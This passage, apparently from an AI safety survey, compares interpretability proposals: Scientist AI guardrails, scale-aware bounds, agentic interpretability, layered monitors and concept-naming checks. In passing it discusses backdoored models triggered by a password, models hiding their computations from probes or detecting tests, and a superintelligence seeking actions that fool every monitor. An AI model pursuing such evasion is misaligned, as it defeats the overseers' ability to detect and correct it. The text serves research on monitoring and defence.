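In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) propose *Scientist AI*, which would only explain and predict. Companies are mostly building agents, which act to achieve goals. One part of Scientist AI would generate theories to explain the available data, and another would use them to answer questions, giving a probability with each answer. A person could read a summary of the reasons and ask for more detail about any step, as scientists do when they review each other's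 work. Bengio and colleagues expect the theories to be mostly interpretable, like those of human science.

One use would be as a guardrail for an agent. Before the agent acts, the Scientist AI would estimate the probability of harm, and the guardrail would block the action if the estimate was too high. In the standard notation of probability theory, the estimate is an average over theories:

P(harm | action, data) = Σ P(theory | data) × P(harm | theory, action)

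Suppose the data make theory A 90% probable and theory B 10% probable. An action has a 0.1% chance of causing harm under A and a 20% chance under B. The estimated chance of harm is 0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.2, or about 2.1%. If the limit is 1%, the guardrail blocks the action, whereas a system that used only the most probable theory would allow it.

Nobody can add up all possible theories, so a neural network would have to approximate the answer. Bengio and colleagues argue that their training objective has a single best solution, and that more computing power would bring the network closer to it. They contrast this with evidence that today's systems can become more prone to deception with longer training. But a network with limited training could still give a probability that doesn't follow from its theories. Someone could read both theories, find them sensible and still be unable to tell that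 the 2.1% was wrong.

The word "harm" also needs a definition. Bengio and colleagues think it is apparently impossible to formally state the difference between right and wrong behaviour without listing every case. Their system could assign probabilities to several interpretations of an instruction instead of committing to one. That would reduce the specification problem but not solve it, because the system would still have to decide which interpretations are plausible. Their proposal is a research plan, and the evidence for it is mostly theoretical.

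### Bounding what a simple description leaves out

A readable description of a large network has to leave out some detail. Greenspan, Berman and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability*, want to guarantee that the missing detail doesn't matter. They would borrow from *renormalisation*, a set of methods physicists use to work out which small-scale details affect large-scale behaviour. Weather forecasters similarly track temperature and pressure but ignore individual molecules.

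Each step of renormalisation averages out the finest remaining details, then adjusts the description so that its large-scale predictions stay correct. Over many steps, some details become more important and others fade. Suppose a detail changes the result by 0.01 at first. After ten steps, its effect is about 0.00001 if it halves at each step, which is small enough to ignore, but about 10 if it doubles.

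Something similar happens with sparse autoencoders, tools that describe a network's activations as a short list of features. A small one may have a single feature for scientists, while a larger one has separate features for Einstein and Turing. A person might prefer to read the shorter list. The guarantee would then have roughly this form:

|network's output − output according to the short description| ≤ ε, for every input in a stated set

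Compact proofs often failed to give useful bounds because small unexplained errors could build up. Renormalisation might help if researchers could find a description in which such errors shrink. In physics, distance or energy gives a natural order for details, from fine to coarse. Nobody knows the right order for a network, or whether there is only one. Greenspan and colleagues suggest several candidates, including the length of text over which a pattern holds, and warn that a bad choice could produce a description that nobody can interpret.

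They present an agenda and don't claim to have such a bound for a language model. Where a guarantee isn't possible, they would settle for a diagnostic that indicates when it is safe to ignore the details. That would be useful, but it might miss the cases that worry safety researchers most, such as a model that misbehaves only after it reads a certain password. Averaged over ordinary text, the parts that recognise the password have almost no effect, so they look like details to ignore. A worst-case bound would have to account for those parts. The description might then grow until it was no longer simple, as the certified circuits did when Hadad and colleagues enlarged the region the circuits had to cover.

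### Asking the model to teach

Been Kim, John Hewitt, Neel Nanda and colleagues proposed in 2025 that language models should explain themselves in conversation, an approach they call *agentic interpretability*. The model would track what a person understands and adapt its explanations accordingly. This might work for superhuman concepts. The grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's ideas had only a few examples of each and couldn't ask questions, such as why the bishop should go to g5 first.

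The proposal gives up completeness to be useful. Its authors consider it less suitable for high-stakes decisions about a model that may be deceptive, since it relies on the model's cooperation. It is also hard to evaluate, because each person's questions affect the model's answers.

There is no formal check. People can test particular answers by running the model again, as the bank could have done before telling the rejected applicant to find a guarantor, but the rest of the conversation stays unchecked.

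### Several imperfect signals or one complete explanation

Nanda has also argued that without major breakthroughs, neither interpretability nor tests of a model's behaviour will be highly reliable against superintelligence, AI far more capable than people. He tentatively takes "highly reliable" to mean a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe. Existing tools miss features and misdescribe others, and nobody has a true explanation to compare their results with. Networks also seem to contain many odd or half-learned rules that don't fit a neat explanation. Finding a circuit for deception would be alarming, but failing to find one wouldn't prove that none exists. A capable model might arrange its computations so that the tools couldn't read them.

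He used to think interpretability was a realistic route to high reliability, because a deceptive model can easily produce the right outputs but faking its internal processes should be harder. He still thinks faking them may be harder, but now thinks it is a mistake to demand rigour from behavioural tests while overlooking equally basic problems with interpretability.

Nanda therefore recommends combining several imperfect signals. A probe that needs little compute could continuously scan a model's activations and, when it flags something suspicious, trigger a slower system that reads the chain of thought. Interpretability could also improve behavioural tests, for example by steering a model's activations to keep it from detecting that it is being tested. Even a weak signal is worth adding if its errors differ from those of the others.

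Three independent checks that each catch 90% of dangerous actions would together miss only one in a thousand, which meets Nanda's standard. But if 2% of dangerous actions can fool all three, the checks are not independent, and they will miss at least 2%, twenty times as many. Improving the checks on other actions won't lower that minimum. A superintelligent model trying to avoid detection would look for actions that fool all three.

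The best reason to keep pursuing complete explanations is that they would cover dangers nobody has thought of, whereas monitors mostly check for dangers that people have already imagined. Orgad and colleagues argue that alignment can't be fully established without interpretability, because alignment concerns what a model is optimising for. Researchers also used a detailed explanation of the bracket circuit to predict a failure, which they could then provoke.

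However, that circuit came from a small model doing a simple task. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that more capable models may do complex tasks in ways that no simple description can capture, which would limit how far this work can go. Nanda accepts that large numbers of AI systems working on the problem could find methods he can't foresee. Combining signals is the realistic choice for models already in use, because nobody has a complete explanation of any of them, but it is much less convincing as a permanent plan for superintelligence.

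### From the checked object to the sentence

Even a complete explanation has to be put into words before most people can use it, and those words can be wrong when the underlying explanation is right. For example, the patching test shows that to do the task, the model needs the neuron that detects quotation marks, but it doesn't show that "quote detector" is a good name for that neuron. The researchers chose the name by looking at when the neuron was active. When they examined the circuit's nodes on ordinary code, some kept a single clear meaning and others didn't, and someone who knows only the names can't tell which ones did.

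A cautious description can be too vague to be useful. Orgad and colleagues call translating internal signals into meaningful concepts a critical bottleneck, and point out that "layers 7 and 9 interact together" isn't specific enough to help a developer find a fault. "The model is checking whether the user is an expert" would help her more, but it goes beyond what a patching test can establish.

Barbiero and colleagues try to make the meaning of a word checkable. Under their condition, any change that increases some quality in the user's opinion must also increase the model's score for that quality:

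if user's score(changed input) > user's score(input), then model's score(changed input) > model's score(input)

For example, enlarging an apple in a picture should raise the model's score for "size". If the score falls, it doesn't measure what the user means by the word. A program can run this comparison once it has the user's scores, so part of the translation can be checked formally. But people can supply those scores only for concepts they already have, so no player could have supplied them for an idea that only AlphaZero used. The model's scores could also match the user's on every picture tested and differ on the next.

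Translating the sentence back is another possible check. The natural language autoencoders did this, but their descriptions could pass while containing false claims.

Researchers can instead derive a prediction from the sentence and test it on the model, as they did with the long lists. The prediction has to be clear enough that a test could show it is false, but not every word in the sentence needs a formal definition. This can also work for a superhuman model, as long as people can derive a prediction and recognise the result. However, any useful sentence implies more than anyone can test, and people still have to decide whether the failures they find are exceptions or signs that the sentence is wrong.

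| Proposal | What a person reads | What a machine checks | What connects the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prover-verifier training | The model's written solution | A weaker model scores whether it is correct | They are the same text, but it is about the problem and not the model |
| The same, with a separate translator | A rewritten solution | A weaker model scores it, and a program compares the final answers | The final answer only |
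| Weight-sparse transformers | A small circuit with named parts | Whether the circuit is necessary and sufficient on sampled inputs | The circuit is part of the model, but people choose the names; a dense model also needs a trained bridge |
| Scientist AI | Theories and summaries of arguments | No formal check; a network estimates probabilities | Training that should bring the estimates close to what the theories imply |
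| Scale-aware interpretability | A short description of the network | A bound on the effect of missing detail, which researchers have yet to find | The bound, which wouldn't cover the names of the features |
| Agentic interpretability | A conversation with the model | No formal check; people can test particular answers | The model's cooperation, except where someone tests an answer |
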